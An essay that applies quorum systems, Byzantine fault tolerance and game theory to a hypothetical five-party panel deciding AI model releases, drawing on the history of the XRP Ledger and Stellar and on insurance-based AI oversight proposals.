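Open networks have a harder problem, because participants may not know who else belongs. Cachin, Losa and Zanolini (2022), in *Quorum Systems in Permissionless Networks*, observe that participants with separate assumptions still have to coordinate beforehand to make their quorums overlap. They propose that each participant also make assumptions about the assumptions of others. A participant then relies on a group, called a slice, whose members it expects to be correct and to have chosen their own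 slices well. If participant 1 relies on {1, 2} and participant 2 relies on {2, 3}, participant 1 in effect relies on all three. The conversion replaces each member only once, whereas here the set of participants relied on keeps growing until it contains a slice for every member.

Faulty participants can exploit this reliance by lying about their own assumptions. Cachin and colleagues therefore define a *league* as a group whose correct members still have overlapping quorums, and a quorum with no faulty members, even when faulty participants misreport their choices. Choosing slices from local knowledge may not be enough to form a group that can reach consensus. *On the Minimal Knowledge Required for Solving Stellar Consensus* (2023) proves this for participants who know only as much about the membership as Byzantine consensus requires. They first have to run a procedure to learn more about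 the system.

### Who could collect the lists

If the clerk circulates all the lists, every member learns who distrusts whom. The clerk could instead publish only the common list, but the members would then have to trust the clerk to compile it correctly, and it would still reveal some of their suspicions. L would see {L, A1} on the common list and conclude that at least one of G, A2 and S had listed the two together.

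Like G, L may want to keep its suspicions private, since it would be accusing its own regulator of being open to capture. Both could be tempted to understate their suspicions, which can leave the whole panel unprotected. Suppose G privately fears that L and A1 would act together but lists them separately. G then has no quorum of three, so {G, A2, S} is no longer binding. The common rule becomes any four of the five parties, and L and A1 can block every decision by refusing to sign, even though A2 and S stated their fears honestly.

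The parties may be able to avoid this by negotiating the common list directly. Someone proposes {L, A1}, {G}, {A2}, {S}, and anyone can run the three-set test on it. Each party then checks in private that every set it fears is contained in one of the proposed sets. G could accept this proposal without showing its own list to anyone. The panel could also justify {L, A1} by a neutral rule, such as always counting an auditor and a company that pays it as one block, so that nobody has to accuse L or A1 of anything.

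This works for the panel because one shared list can cover all its members' fears. No shared list can do that in the five-process example, so the parties would have to leave some fears uncovered. Process 1 would have to accept a list that ignores the joint failure of processes 3, 4 and 5. It has a reason to accept, since by the theorem no joint decision was possible in that case anyway, but it would need to know the other processes' lists to be sure of this.

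### Being bound without having signed

The claim that no party is worse off refers only to which failures it can survive. Each panel member includes itself in all its own quorums, so while it uses its own list, it never acts on a decision that it hasn't supported. The common rule removes that safeguard, so G, A2 and S can bind L to a refusal, and L, A1, A2 and S can bind G to a release. This doesn't matter for computers, but a company or a regulator may have good reason to object.

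L could agree in a contract to accept decisions it voted against, but G may not be free to do the same. If a statute makes G responsible for licensing models, signatures from four other organisations don't replace G's licence, however well the rule tolerates failures. The rule also treats G and S as equals, although the law may give enforcement powers to G and none to S.

The panel could require G's signature on every release in addition to a binding set of signatures. That would respect G's legal authority, but the panel could not approve a release while G is silent, which is one of the failures the common list was supposed to cover.

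## Setting votes, vetoes, defaults and incentives

If every release needs G's signature, G can block a release by not responding. Whether the panel should accept this depends on what it is deciding and on what happens to the model in the meantime.

### Facts need fewer signatures than judgements

Suppose the panel wants to record that the model scored 43 on an agreed test. All five parties hold the same log and can check the score in it. Signatures from one core set are then enough, because at least one signatory is correct and a correct party signs only what it has checked. Under the common list {L, A1}, {G}, {A2}, {S}, G and A2 form a core set. L and A1 do not, because {L, A1} is on the list, which means they might invent a score together.

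Cachin and Tackmann define a core set as minimal, so it has *f* + 1 parties if any *f* might fail. Malkhi and Reiter's readers needed *f* + 1 matching copies when reports carried no signatures. The course notes *Do we have a quorum?* also describe self-verifying data, where a reader can detect any change a faulty server makes, so one copy is enough.

The panel must still be able to collect a core set after some parties fail, which it can do as long as no two fail-prone sets together contain everyone. If two did, the parties in one could stop responding, and the remaining parties could all be faulty, so their signatures would prove nothing. This test is easier to pass than the three-set test. The shared list {L, A1}, {G, S}, {A2} passes it, so a panel with that list could still certify test scores, even though it could not make a joint decision on a release. A list with both {G, S} and {L,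 A1, A2} fails both tests.

Correct parties can disagree about whether a model that scored 43 is safe enough to release, because that is a judgement. Without anyone lying, G and A2 might sign "safe enough" while L and S sign "too dangerous". Both pairs are core sets, so the panel needs the full quorums of the common rule (any four parties, or G, A2 and S), which cannot support opposite answers.

It can be hard to tell whether a question is factual. Whether a model refused a request, for example, may depend on how a grader reads an evasive reply. L has a reason to call such questions factual, since it then needs only one signature from outside its own block, such as A2's. The panel should therefore classify its questions before anyone knows the answers. Where honest parties could misread the evidence, it should also require more signatures than a bare core set, in line with He and Yu's separate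 count for honest mistakes.

### Two ways for a vote to go wrong

A voting rule can let a dangerous model through or block a safe one, and the table compares five rules on both errors. The columns on faulty parties assume that every party that isn't faulty votes correctly. The percentages instead assume that all five parties are honest and that each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging any model. The 10% figure is invented.

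| Rule for release | Faulty parties needed to approve a dangerous model | Faulty parties needed to block a safe one | Dangerous models approved by honest error | Safe models blocked by honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | Three | Three | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Any three that include G | G and two others | G alone, or any three | 0.52% | 10.3% |
| The common rule | G, A2 and S, or any four | Any two except L with A1 | 0.13% | 7.4% |
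| Any four | Four | Two | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Unanimity | Five | One | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving G a veto over a majority decision does little to keep dangerous models out, and it blocks about twelve times as many safe ones. Requiring any four votes lets fewer dangerous models through and blocks fewer safe ones than the veto does. The case for the veto therefore has to rest on G's legal authority, or on evidence that G judges better than the others.

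The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, a simple majority gives the lowest expected harm when approving a dangerous model is less than nine times as bad. Requiring four votes is best between nine and about 730 times, and unanimity is best above that. Shared blind spots weaken this argument for high thresholds. If all five parties use the same test suite and always err together, every rule in the table approves 10% of dangerous models.

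A majority rule also needs everyone to hold the same record of the votes, such as by using Dolev and Strong's method, because two groups of three may share only one party, and that party could vote differently in each group. The common rule avoids this problem. The groups that can block a decision under it are exactly its core sets, and no group that the panel thinks might fail together can block a decision alone.

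### Parties that lie but do not stall

The bare count allows for only one faulty party among five, because two might go silent. Some parties would lie to get their way but don't want to stall the decision. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) calls them *alive-but-corrupt*. Such a party tries to produce conflicting decisions, but if it can't, it helps the group decide. On a payment network, for example, an attacker can profit from spending the same money twice but usually gains nothing by halting the network, and may lose fees.

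Their procedure separates the parties that vote from the users who rely on the result:

1. One party proposes a decision, and the others vote for the first valid proposal they receive.
2. Once a share *q*ᵣ of the parties has voted for it, each party that sees those votes locks onto the proposal and votes a second time. It unlocks only if a share *q*ᵣ of the parties report that they are not locked.
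3. A user treats the proposal as final after counting a share *q*꜀ of the votes in both rounds. Each user chooses its own *q*꜀, which must be at least *q*ᵣ.

Any group of size *q*꜀ shares at least *q*꜀ + *q*ᵣ − 1 of the parties with any group of size *q*ᵣ. Decisions stay consistent while the combined share of Byzantine and alive-but-corrupt parties is below that overlap. Liveness requires only that parties that might go silent make up at most 1 − *q*꜀ of the total. With *q*ᵣ at 70% and *q*꜀ at 80%, the procedure tolerates 20% Byzantine parties and, apart from rounding, another 30% that are alive-but-corrupt.

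If the panel sets both thresholds at four votes, it can tolerate one party that behaves arbitrarily and a second that lies but does not stall. A user who waits for five votes is safe against three liars, but a single silent party will keep that user waiting forever. Each extra vote a user demands reduces by one the number of silent parties the user can tolerate. A hospital could require five signatures for a model while a games company requires four, and both could rely on the same vote. Malkhi and colleagues suggest that a user might likewise demand more votes for a $1 million payment than for a $5 one.

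Users can also gain safety by waiting longer. A user who believes that messages take at most a time Δ can accept a decision once a share *q*ᵣ of the parties report that 2Δ has passed since they locked, without a contradictory proposal or a change of proposer. The wait is 2Δ because the proposal needs up to Δ to reach everyone, and any sign of a conflict needs up to Δ to come back. For a panel whose messages arrive within a day, this amounts to a two-day objection period. *Orcaella* (2026) offers a related option, in which users who want protection against additional equivocators wait for two more message delays.

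A user who assumes too few liars may accept a decision that later turns out to conflict with another. Malkhi and colleagues propose that the user then adopt a more cautious assumption and reread the record. This could work while L runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it, but it would not help once L has published the model's parameters.

### Why the panel needs a default

A panel that sets no limit on delays may wait forever, even if nobody lies. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in 1985, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, for groups in which every message eventually arrives and at most one party stops working.

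The panel can illustrate their argument. Its possible starting positions can be listed from five votes for refusal to five for release, with one party's vote changing at each step. The two ends of the list lead to different decisions, so somewhere in the list two neighboring positions must also lead to different decisions. Suppose they differ only in G's vote. If G goes silent, the other four have the same information in both positions and must decide the same way. In at least one of the two positions, then, either decision is still possible, depending on whether G's messages arrive in time.

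The rest of the proof shows that the panel can stay undecided. A single message could force a decision only if the outcome depended on whether it arrived before or after some other message. That order can matter only if both messages go to the same party. But that party might then stop responding, and the others would have to decide without knowing which message it received first. So there is always an order of delivery that delays the decision.

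Fischer and colleagues conclude that every such procedure has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one party's delay can hold up all the others. The others cannot tell whether the missing party has stopped or is merely slow. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways out, either making assumptions about timing or guaranteeing only that a decision is reached with probability 1. The consensus procedure that uses a shared coin takes the second way out, but it still cannot guarantee a decision by a set date.

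Enforced deadlines end the wait for votes, but there may still be too few votes for either answer, so the panel needs a default.

### Who gains from delay

The panel could choose "no release without agreement", which keeps the model off the market until a binding set of parties approves it. Or it could choose "release unless blocked", which lets L release the model after the deadline unless a binding set has signed a refusal.

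| | No release without agreement | Release unless blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from delay | Parties that oppose the release or fear blame for it | L, and anyone who profits from the release |
| An easy way to delay | Ask for one more test | Hand over documents late |
| Silent parties that can secure the default | Any two except L with A1 | L with any one of G, A2 or S, among other pairs |

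Under "release unless blocked", L needs only one party outside its block to miss the deadline, and that could be an honest regulator waiting for its minister. L would also gain from each day of access it withheld from an evaluator. Such shortfalls do occur, as when SecureBio received four of its promised five days with Astra. The panel could reduce this advantage by starting the clock only when a core set certifies that the evaluators have the access they were promised.

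The default also affects which kind of fault L might commit. If deadlock keeps the model off the market, L has good reason to keep the procedure moving, and the panel can plausibly treat it as alive-but-corrupt. If deadlock releases the model, L can get the release it wants by stalling, so the panel must count L among the parties that might go silent and loses the gain from Flexible BFT.

"No release without agreement" is the better default when a release can't be undone, as with published parameters, because the panel can still approve a delayed model later. However, G and S could use this default to keep a useful model from the public simply by not voting. If a model is already in service, requiring agreement before any change favors L, because the model stays in service during a deadlock. The panel could let a core set suspend the service for two weeks by certifying an agreed emergency,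 such as the theft of the model, and require a full quorum to extend the suspension.

### Parties that follow their own interests

So far we have treated each party as either correct or faulty. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) argues that this is too simple when participants have different owners. Its BAR model has three kinds of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the procedure even when it is against their interests, and rational ones depart from it whenever that benefits them. Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a service in which people store backups of one another's files. The service assumes there are no altruists and tolerates up to (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine participants out of *n*, which is one on a panel of five.

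Contradictory signed statements are the easiest misconduct to punish, since they amount to a confession. Aiyer and colleagues found what they call "passive-aggressive" behaviour harder. A participant may say nothing, leaving outsiders with one party's word against another's. Or it may choose a permitted but unhelpful reply, such as reporting that time has run out when it could have passed on a request. Their design deals with this in several ways:

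- A participant can refuse to serve another that has not sent an expected message.
- Each permitted reply costs the sender about the same, so nobody picks the unhelpful one to save effort.
- Participants can impose extra work, called penance, on anyone they judge to be late.
- Requests can go through the group's shared record, so that a quorum can prove that a participant never answered.

A panel could copy most of these. If a finding of "insufficient evidence" takes one line to write and an approval or refusal takes forty pages, busy auditors will be tempted to choose "insufficient evidence" to save work. Requiring equally detailed reasons for all three removes that temptation. Requests for documents could go through a register that every member sees, so that a core set can certify that L has not answered.

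Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational participants gain far more from the service than they give up by taking part, but L may see the panel mainly as an obstacle. They also assume that rational participants do not collude, and count any who do as Byzantine. If L and A1 colluded, they would already exceed the one Byzantine member that a panel of five can tolerate.

### Rules that hold up against coalitions

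Game theorists usually test a rule by checking whether any one player would gain by breaking it. If none would, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, but two players may still gain by breaking the rule together. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each receives 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two receive 2 and the rest receive nothing. In every other case, everyone receives nothing. When all choose 0, no player gains by switching alone, but any two gain by switching together.

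*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) therefore calls an arrangement *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can break it in a way that benefits even one member. A benefit to one member counts because that member might control the others or pay them to join. This definition fits L and A1 well, since L could share its gains from a release with A1 through future fees.

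Resilience protects against players who seek a gain, but others may break the rules for unforeseen reasons. An arrangement is *t*-immune if up to *t* such players cannot make the players who follow it worse off, and (*k*, *t*)-robust if it is both *k*-resilient and *t*-immune. In Halpern's example of the difference, each party to a negotiation receives 2 if everyone stays at the table. Anyone who leaves receives 1, and those who remain then receive nothing. No coalition gains by leaving, so the arrangement is resilient against coalitions of any size, but one irrational departure leaves everyone else with nothing. A unanimity rule has the same weakness, even when all the parties want the panel to succeed.

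Robust arrangements often need a mediator, a trusted outsider who collects what each player knows and tells each what to do. Halpern summarises when the players can replace the mediator by talking among themselves. If they don't know one another's interests, coping with *k* self-interested parties and *t* unpredictable ones takes more than 3*k* + 3*t* players. Five can therefore cope with one self-interested party or one unpredictable one, but not both. If they know one another's interests and can threaten a punishment that would leave everyone worse off, more than 2*k* + 3*t* players are enough. Five could then cope with a coalition of L and A1, but only if no one else misbehaves. If there is no limit on how long messages can be delayed, Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that a group needs more than 4(*k* + *t*) members in general.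 Five can then cope with only one party of either kind.

These results preserve good incentives that a mediator has already created, but don't create them where a party profits from a bad release. There is also a limit to how large a coalition any sensible voting rule can resist. *Consensus in Equilibrium* (2019) shows that a yes-or-no decision can withstand a coalition of all but one party in equilibrium only if it is the exclusive-or of the votes, so the answer is yes when an odd number of parties vote yes. On a panel of five, three yes votes would release the model, four would stop it and five would release it. A panel that wants extra yes votes to count in a model's favour must accept that a large enough coalition could gain by cheating.

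### Gaining by overstating distrust

A party with a stake in the result could exploit its freedom to choose its own trust assumption, giving itself a veto that the voting rule doesn't grant. Suppose the default is "no release without agreement" and G wants to avoid blame for approving anything. G declares that it fears {L, A1, A2} as a group, in addition to {S}. L's original list includes {G} and {S}. Together, the sets {L, A1, A2}, {G} and {S} contain everyone, and both G and L have listed {S}, so the panel fails the B3 test. No joint decision is possible, and the model stays off the market.

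L has the same opportunity under "release unless blocked". It can remove every binding way to refuse by adding {G, S} to its list, as in the earlier example. Its model then goes on sale when the deadline passes.

A party can gain by exaggerating its fears even if the process doesn't collapse. If L claims to fear {G, S}, the panel might invite a new member, X, that L prefers, or replace an auditor that L says it distrusts. Such claims are hard to disprove because a party may list a failure without expecting it to happen.

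Parties could fix their lists before a particular model comes up, when they know less about which exaggeration would help them. The panel could also accept a fear only if several parties hold it or if it comes with a reason others can check, such as a payment or a shared host. Both precautions would sometimes exclude a justified fear that one party cannot prove. That party could still apply its own stricter list when deciding which test reports to believe.

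### What it costs an auditor to stay silent

As an example with invented figures, suppose A1 cares only about money and has found a fault in L's model. If A1 reports the fault, L will switch to another auditor and A1 will lose $2 million in repeat fees. If A1 says nothing, it has a 10% chance of being exposed.

If A1 stays silent about the fault, it saves $2 million but runs a 10% chance of exposure. A1 therefore reports the fault only if exposure would cost it more than $20 million. In general, the penalty must exceed *V*/*p*, where *V* is the income at stake and *p* is the chance of exposure. If exposure also ends the contract with L, A1 loses the $2 million as well, so a fine of just over $18 million is enough.

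A $20 million penalty may fail to deter an auditor with $5 million in assets, since the auditor can lose only what it has. The panel would do better to change the chance of exposure and the income that A1 risks by reporting. If the chance of exposure rises to 50%, the required penalty falls to $4 million. If someone other than L appoints and pays A1, the income at risk may fall to zero.

Abraham and colleagues use uncertainty to similar effect. In their scheme, several players hold pieces of a secret, and each may want to collect the others' pieces while withholding its own. The players exchange pieces over many rounds, but only one randomly chosen round contains the real secret, and nobody can recognise it beforehand. If anyone withholds a piece, the exchange stops. Let α be the chance that a given round is real. Suppose learning the secret along with everyone else is worth 10 to a player,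 learning it alone is worth 15, and nobody learning it is worth 0. Withholding yields 15α on average, which is no better than the 10 from sharing as long as α is at most two-thirds. A panel could apply the same idea by mixing models with known faults into auditor A1's work, so that A1 never knows which of its reports will be checked.

### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Several American proposals would have the government set safety goals and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that AI companies meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the companies would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to pay for damage from a danger it overlooked, so it would have a financial reason to assess the risk correctly.

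An insurer that faced A1's choice would lose money if a hidden fault caused a claim, whether or not anyone could show that it knew about the fault. L would still pay the insurer, but the payment would not give it a reason to ignore dangers. If the insurer also hired A1, G might no longer have to list {L, A1} as a group.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites a precedent from 1752, when Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia that encouraged building in brick and spread fire-prevention practices. House fires were common enough to show which kinds of houses tended to burn, but nobody has comparable records of disasters caused by AI.

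Supporters of licensed verifiers deny that their model lets the company judge itself. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard are three separate organisations. This is better than a lab setting and marking its own tests, but it doesn't answer the objection about who chooses the tester. A stronger reply is that insurers need verifiers too. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune says that nobody outside the AI companies can tell excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. If so, an insurer can't charge a careless company more, and a company can't lower its premium by being careful.

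CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* draws a similar conclusion from the lack of data on losses. It recommends licensed verifiers and a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation. It also recommends that Congress prepare a public backstop like the one for nuclear accidents, because private insurers could not cover catastrophic losses that affect many policyholders at once.

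Such large losses weaken the incentive insurance is supposed to provide. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an insurer with $1 billion in capital covers a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer can lose only its capital, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to demand precautions that cost more than $1 million a year. A public backstop would pay the victims, but it wouldn't correct the insurer's incentive unless the government charged for the risk it took on.

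Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds to bring in more capital. Investors put up money, which a separate company holds as collateral, and the AI developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors can lose the collateral. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover before licensing a developer. Someone would have to certify that the catastrophe met the definition, and investors would have a financial reason to dispute it. If the definition is precise enough to check, a core set could sign that certification.

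Insurance of either kind also depends on the law making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, because a company that victims cannot sue has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. Even with liability, insurers may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. A post for the Institute for Law & AI, by someone who works for a company that insures AI risks, leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers.

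The two proposals can be combined. Miles Brundage, whose institute AVERI promotes independent audits, told Fortune in January 2026 that insurers or investors could push AI companies to hire auditors. If insurers made an audit a condition of cover and chose the auditor, the auditor's next contract would depend on a client that loses money when the audit misses something. The panel would still have to look for links between the insurer and the auditor. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up in the insurance market.

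## What happened in networks whose members choose whom to trust

The XRP Ledger and Stellar are payment networks whose members have to keep one common record. In both, computers called validators vote on which payments to add to the record. Anyone can run a validator, but each member chooses which validators' votes to count. Both networks have run for more than a decade, so their history gives some idea of what happens in practice when members decide separately whom to trust.

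### How much the lists have to overlap

On the XRP Ledger, every participant keeps a *unique node list* of validators that it trusts not to conspire against it. The validators exchange proposals for the next batch of payments and drop any payment that too few others support. A participant treats a batch as final once 80% of the validators on its list have signed it, so it can tolerate a fifth of them failing.

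Two participants with different lists might accept conflicting batches if their lists have too few names in common. The network's designers wrote in 2014 that an overlap of 20% was enough. Armknecht, Karame and colleagues argued in *Ripple* a year later that it had to exceed 40%. Suppose two lists of 100 names share 40. The 60 validators that are only on the first list and 20 of the shared ones can sign one batch, while the 60 that are only on the second list and the other 20 shared ones sign a conflicting batch. Each batch then has the 80 signatures it needs, although no validator has signed both.

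Ripple, the company that develops the ledger's software, accepted the higher figure and apologised for the error. It added that the live network was safe because its own validators all used the same list.

Both estimates assumed that a validator could not send different votes to different participants without being caught. *Analysis of the XRP Ledger Consensus Protocol* (Chase and MacBrough, 2018) dropped that assumption. Chase and MacBrough worked for Ripple, but their results were less favourable to the ledger than the earlier estimates. If 20 of the shared validators send conflicting votes, their signatures count towards both batches, and participants whose lists share 60 names can still accept different batches. The required overlap therefore rises to about 61%.

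That figure prevents conflicts only within a single round of voting. If no batch reaches 80% in a round, validators may then switch to whichever version has more support. A finished decision is secure only if the honest validators that signed it make up more than half of every participant's list. Suppose each list has 100 validators, and 80 on one list sign a batch. If 20 of the signers are dishonest, 60 honest signatures remain. Another list that omits ten of those 60 validators contains only 50 of them, exactly half, so the lists have to share more than 90 names. Chase and MacBrough proved that an overlap above 90% is enough for safety, but not that every network needs it.

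Amores-Sesar, Cachin and Mićić (2020), in *Security Analysis of Ripple Consensus*, reconstructed the procedure from the ledger's source code and found that a network of only seven validators can split. Validators 1, 2 and 3 use the list {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and validators 5, 6 and 7 use {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. Validator 4 tells the first group that it supports one payment and tells the second group that it supports another. Each group then counts four votes out of five for its own payment, and both payments become final. These choices also fail the B3 test, since validator 1 can act without {5, 6, 7}, validator 7 can act without {1, 2, 3}, and both allow for validator 4 to be faulty.

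### Deadlock with almost identical lists

A network can stop working even when its members' lists of trusted validators overlap almost entirely. Chase and MacBrough describe a network of 102 validators that uses two lists. One contains validators 1 to 101 and the other contains validators 2 to 102, so the lists overlap by 99%. Validators 1 to 51 use the first list and support one version of the record, while validators 52 to 102 use the second list and support another.

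On the first list, 51 validators support the first version and 50 support the second, while on the second list the numbers are reversed. The group using each list therefore sees a majority for its own version and has no reason to switch. Although no validator is faulty, the network stays stuck until people intervene, even if every message arrives. Cachin and Tackmann concluded that the procedure can get stuck unless everyone has the same list.

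Chase and MacBrough proved that with one common list, the network resumes as long as no validator is faulty and messages arrive on time. Amores-Sesar and colleagues found that even with identical lists, one faulty validator can stop progress when the honest validators are split evenly between two payments, by pretending to agree with both sides.

### A default list in place of free choice

The practical solution was a recommended list of validators. In 2018 it had five, and participants either used it unchanged or added one more, usually themselves. By November 2024 the default list had 35. CriptoNoticias counted 201 validators in February 2025, so most were not on the list. A participant that follows the default ignores the votes of unlisted validators, however reliable they may be.

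Participants can still choose another list, but doing so may cut them off from everyone else, so free choice works mainly as a right to leave. According to CryptoSlate's *How to fork XRP Ledger if Ripple acts maliciously*, Ripple's chief technology officer, David Schwartz, agreed that a group whose members list only one another could in effect split the ledger. The two sides would then have separate records and currencies.

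The default list makes trust nearly symmetric among the participants that stay. This fits the theoretical result that a group needing one binding decision can replace its members' separate lists with a common one. But in the theory the common list is built from the members' own lists, whereas most XRP Ledger participants take theirs from a publisher, so whoever maintains the default list has considerable influence over whose votes count.

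### Stellar's quorum slices

Stellar grew out of the XRP Ledger's design. *Why the Stellar Forking Issue Does Not Affect Ripple*, published on the XRP Ledger's website, describes an accidental split in Stellar's record and quotes Stellar's decision to build a new consensus system "with provable correctness". This is a competitor's account, but Stellar did replace its original consensus system.

In the new system, each participant chooses one or more *quorum slices*, groups whose agreement is enough to convince it. A quorum is a set of participants that contains at least one slice for each of its members. Suppose, in the five-party illustration, that G's slice is {G, S}, S's is {S, A2} and A2's is {A2, G}. Then {G, S, A2} is a quorum, because it contains all three slices. The set {G, S} is not a quorum because S also needs A2, so G depends on A2 even though it named only S.

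The network's quorums follow from the participants' separate choices of whom to trust, and careless choices can produce quorums that don't overlap or that depend on a few validators.

*Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (Kim, Kwon and Kim, 2019) examined whom Stellar's validators chose to trust in January 2019. Stellar had 62 validators, 18 of which were already offline. Every slice included at least one of the three validators run by the Stellar Development Foundation, the nonprofit behind the network. Losing any one more validator would have had little effect, but losing any two of the foundation's would have stopped the network completely.

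In one simulation, Kim and colleagues removed two of the 44 active validators, both run by the foundation, when 18 others were already out of action. As a result, 28 more could no longer complete their slices. Losing those 28 stopped another 12, and then the last two. The failure of 4.5% of the active validators had stopped the whole network, whereas a well-arranged network can survive the failure of almost a third.

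Kim and colleagues blamed this concentration partly on participants choosing to trust validators that were well known or that they did business with. Stellar also paid nobody to run a validator. Of the 31 validators that stayed active throughout the three months studied, the foundation ran three, and organisations with business interests in Stellar ran another 23.

These figures describe Stellar in 2019. A brief search found no comparable measurement for 2025 or 2026, so the figures don't establish how many failures the network would survive today. The Stellar Development Foundation was still coordinating repairs in 2025. Its *State archival issue post-mortem* describes how the foundation found a software bug on October 9 and contained it by the next day with the help of validators. The bug had corrupted 478 data entries over the previous 35 days without stopping the network. More validators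 would not have helped if they all ran the same faulty software.

### Four documented halts

| Network | Date | Length | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar | September 20, 2014 | About 11 or 16 hours | Validators ran out of memory |
| Stellar | May 2019 | Not reported | Two validators crashed after many new ones joined |
| XRP Ledger | November 25, 2024 | About 10 minutes | A software bug crashed several computers at similar times |
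| XRP Ledger | February 4, 2025 | 64 minutes | Validators stopped publishing their signatures; cause initially unknown |

Stellar Development Foundation's *Stellar outage post mortem sept 20, 2014* gives the length of the first halt as 11 hours in its summary and 16 hours in its detailed account. That halt happened before Stellar introduced slices.

Stellar's halt in May 2019 is the clearest case of trust choices making a failure worse. *The security of the Coordicide* (2022) recounts that two crashes took down the whole network a month after Kim and colleagues had published a warning that two failures could do so. Stellar then added another validator, but Kim and colleagues did not think this solved the underlying problem.

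The halts on the XRP Ledger had little to do with separate trust lists, since most participants used the default. Chase, in *November 25 XRPL Bug*, explains that the network is designed to put safety before progress when it becomes unstable. During the ten-minute November halt, it processed no payments and nobody lost money. In February 2025, according to The Block's *XRP Ledger's hour-long halt sparks debate over consensus tradeoffs*, validators were still running the consensus procedure, but their signatures weren't getting out and the network fragmented. Bitcoinist's *XRP Ledger Halted For 1 Hour* reports that validators restarted the network before the cause was known.

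None of these accounts attributes a halt to a validator lying. Bugs, overloaded machines and dependence on the same few validators were enough.

InFTF's *Negative UNL* describes a proposal for the XRP Ledger to handle validators that fail one after another. The network temporarily stops counting a silent validator and requires agreement from 80% of the rest. Ten validators can then lose four, one at a time, and continue with six, whereas a fixed requirement of eight would stop them at the third loss. The method would not help a panel of five. After one member went silent, 80% of the remaining four would round up to four, so a second silent member would still stop the panel.

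### How many conflicting versions can survive

When lists overlap too little, correct parties can accept conflicting statements from the same dishonest sender. Bezerra, Kuznetsov and Koroleva (2021), in *Relaxed Reliable Broadcast for Decentralized Trust*, show how to calculate the greatest possible number:

1. Choose a combination of failures, and choose one quorum for each correct party.
2. Draw a line between two correct parties if their chosen quorums share a correct member. Those two can't accept different versions.
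3. Find the largest group of parties with no lines between them. Each member of that group could accept a different version.
4. Repeat this for every other choice of failures and quorums, and take the largest result.

In their example there are four parties. Party 3 is the sender and is faulty, and the other three have these quorums:

| Party | Quorums |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} |
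| 4 | {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} |

Suppose party 3 is dishonest, and party 1 uses the quorum {1, 2, 3}, party 2 uses {2, 3, 4} and party 4 uses {2, 4}. The parties can't accept different versions, because all three quorums include party 2, which is honest and supports only one version. But if party 4 uses {3, 4} instead, its quorum shares only party 3 with party 1's. Party 3 can then send one version to parties 1 and 2 and another to party 4.

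These four parties can end up with at most two versions, because any quorum of party 1 shares a correct member with any quorum of party 2. Calculating this limit can take far too long for large networks, but a small panel can do it by hand.

The same limit of two versions applies to the panel under the incompatible lists that gave L the quorum {L, A1, A2} and G the quorum {G, S}. If only A2 is faulty, it can send one version of its findings to L and A1 and another to G and S, so L and G can accept different versions. A third version can't be accepted, because L's quorums always share a correct member with A1's, and G's always share one with S's.

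Bezerra and colleagues also have the sender sign its statements. A party that sees two signed versions of the same statement forwards both as proof of misconduct, and every correct party eventually receives the proof. This exposes the sender but doesn't undo what the parties did before the proof arrived.

Parties can also get stuck between two decisions without any dishonesty. *Semitopology* (Gabbay, 2023) gives an example in which the groups {0, 1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} can each act together. The first group decides "true" and the last decides "false". Participant 3 can act only with 2 and 4, which have committed to opposite answers, so it can't decide anything. An auditor that needed approval from two regulators could end up in the same position.

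### How far this applies to oversight bodies

The 90% figure comes from the way validators on the XRP Ledger change sides between rounds, so it does not transfer to a panel that doesn't use that procedure. Such a panel can run the B3 test on its actual lists and will often find that they can differ by more. A panel of ten or fewer could exceed 90% overlap only by using identical lists, because two different lists of ten names can overlap by at most 90%.

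The concentration of trust in Stellar is a more relevant warning. Stellar's most active validators knew one another by name, as oversight bodies do. All 31 that stayed active had published their identities, and familiarity made participants more likely to choose the same few. Labs and regulators could just as easily all come to rely on one respected testing institute. With five parties there are only ten pairs, so the panel can check beforehand what happens if any two of them fail.

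Law changes the options more than size does. A dissatisfied group on the XRP Ledger can leave with its own copy of the record, but a lab can't leave its regulator's jurisdiction and keep selling there. A regulator with a legal veto can also stop everything by staying silent, much as two of the foundation's validators could on Stellar. Regulators in different countries can still reach opposite decisions. That may be workable for a service the lab can block in one country, but not for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

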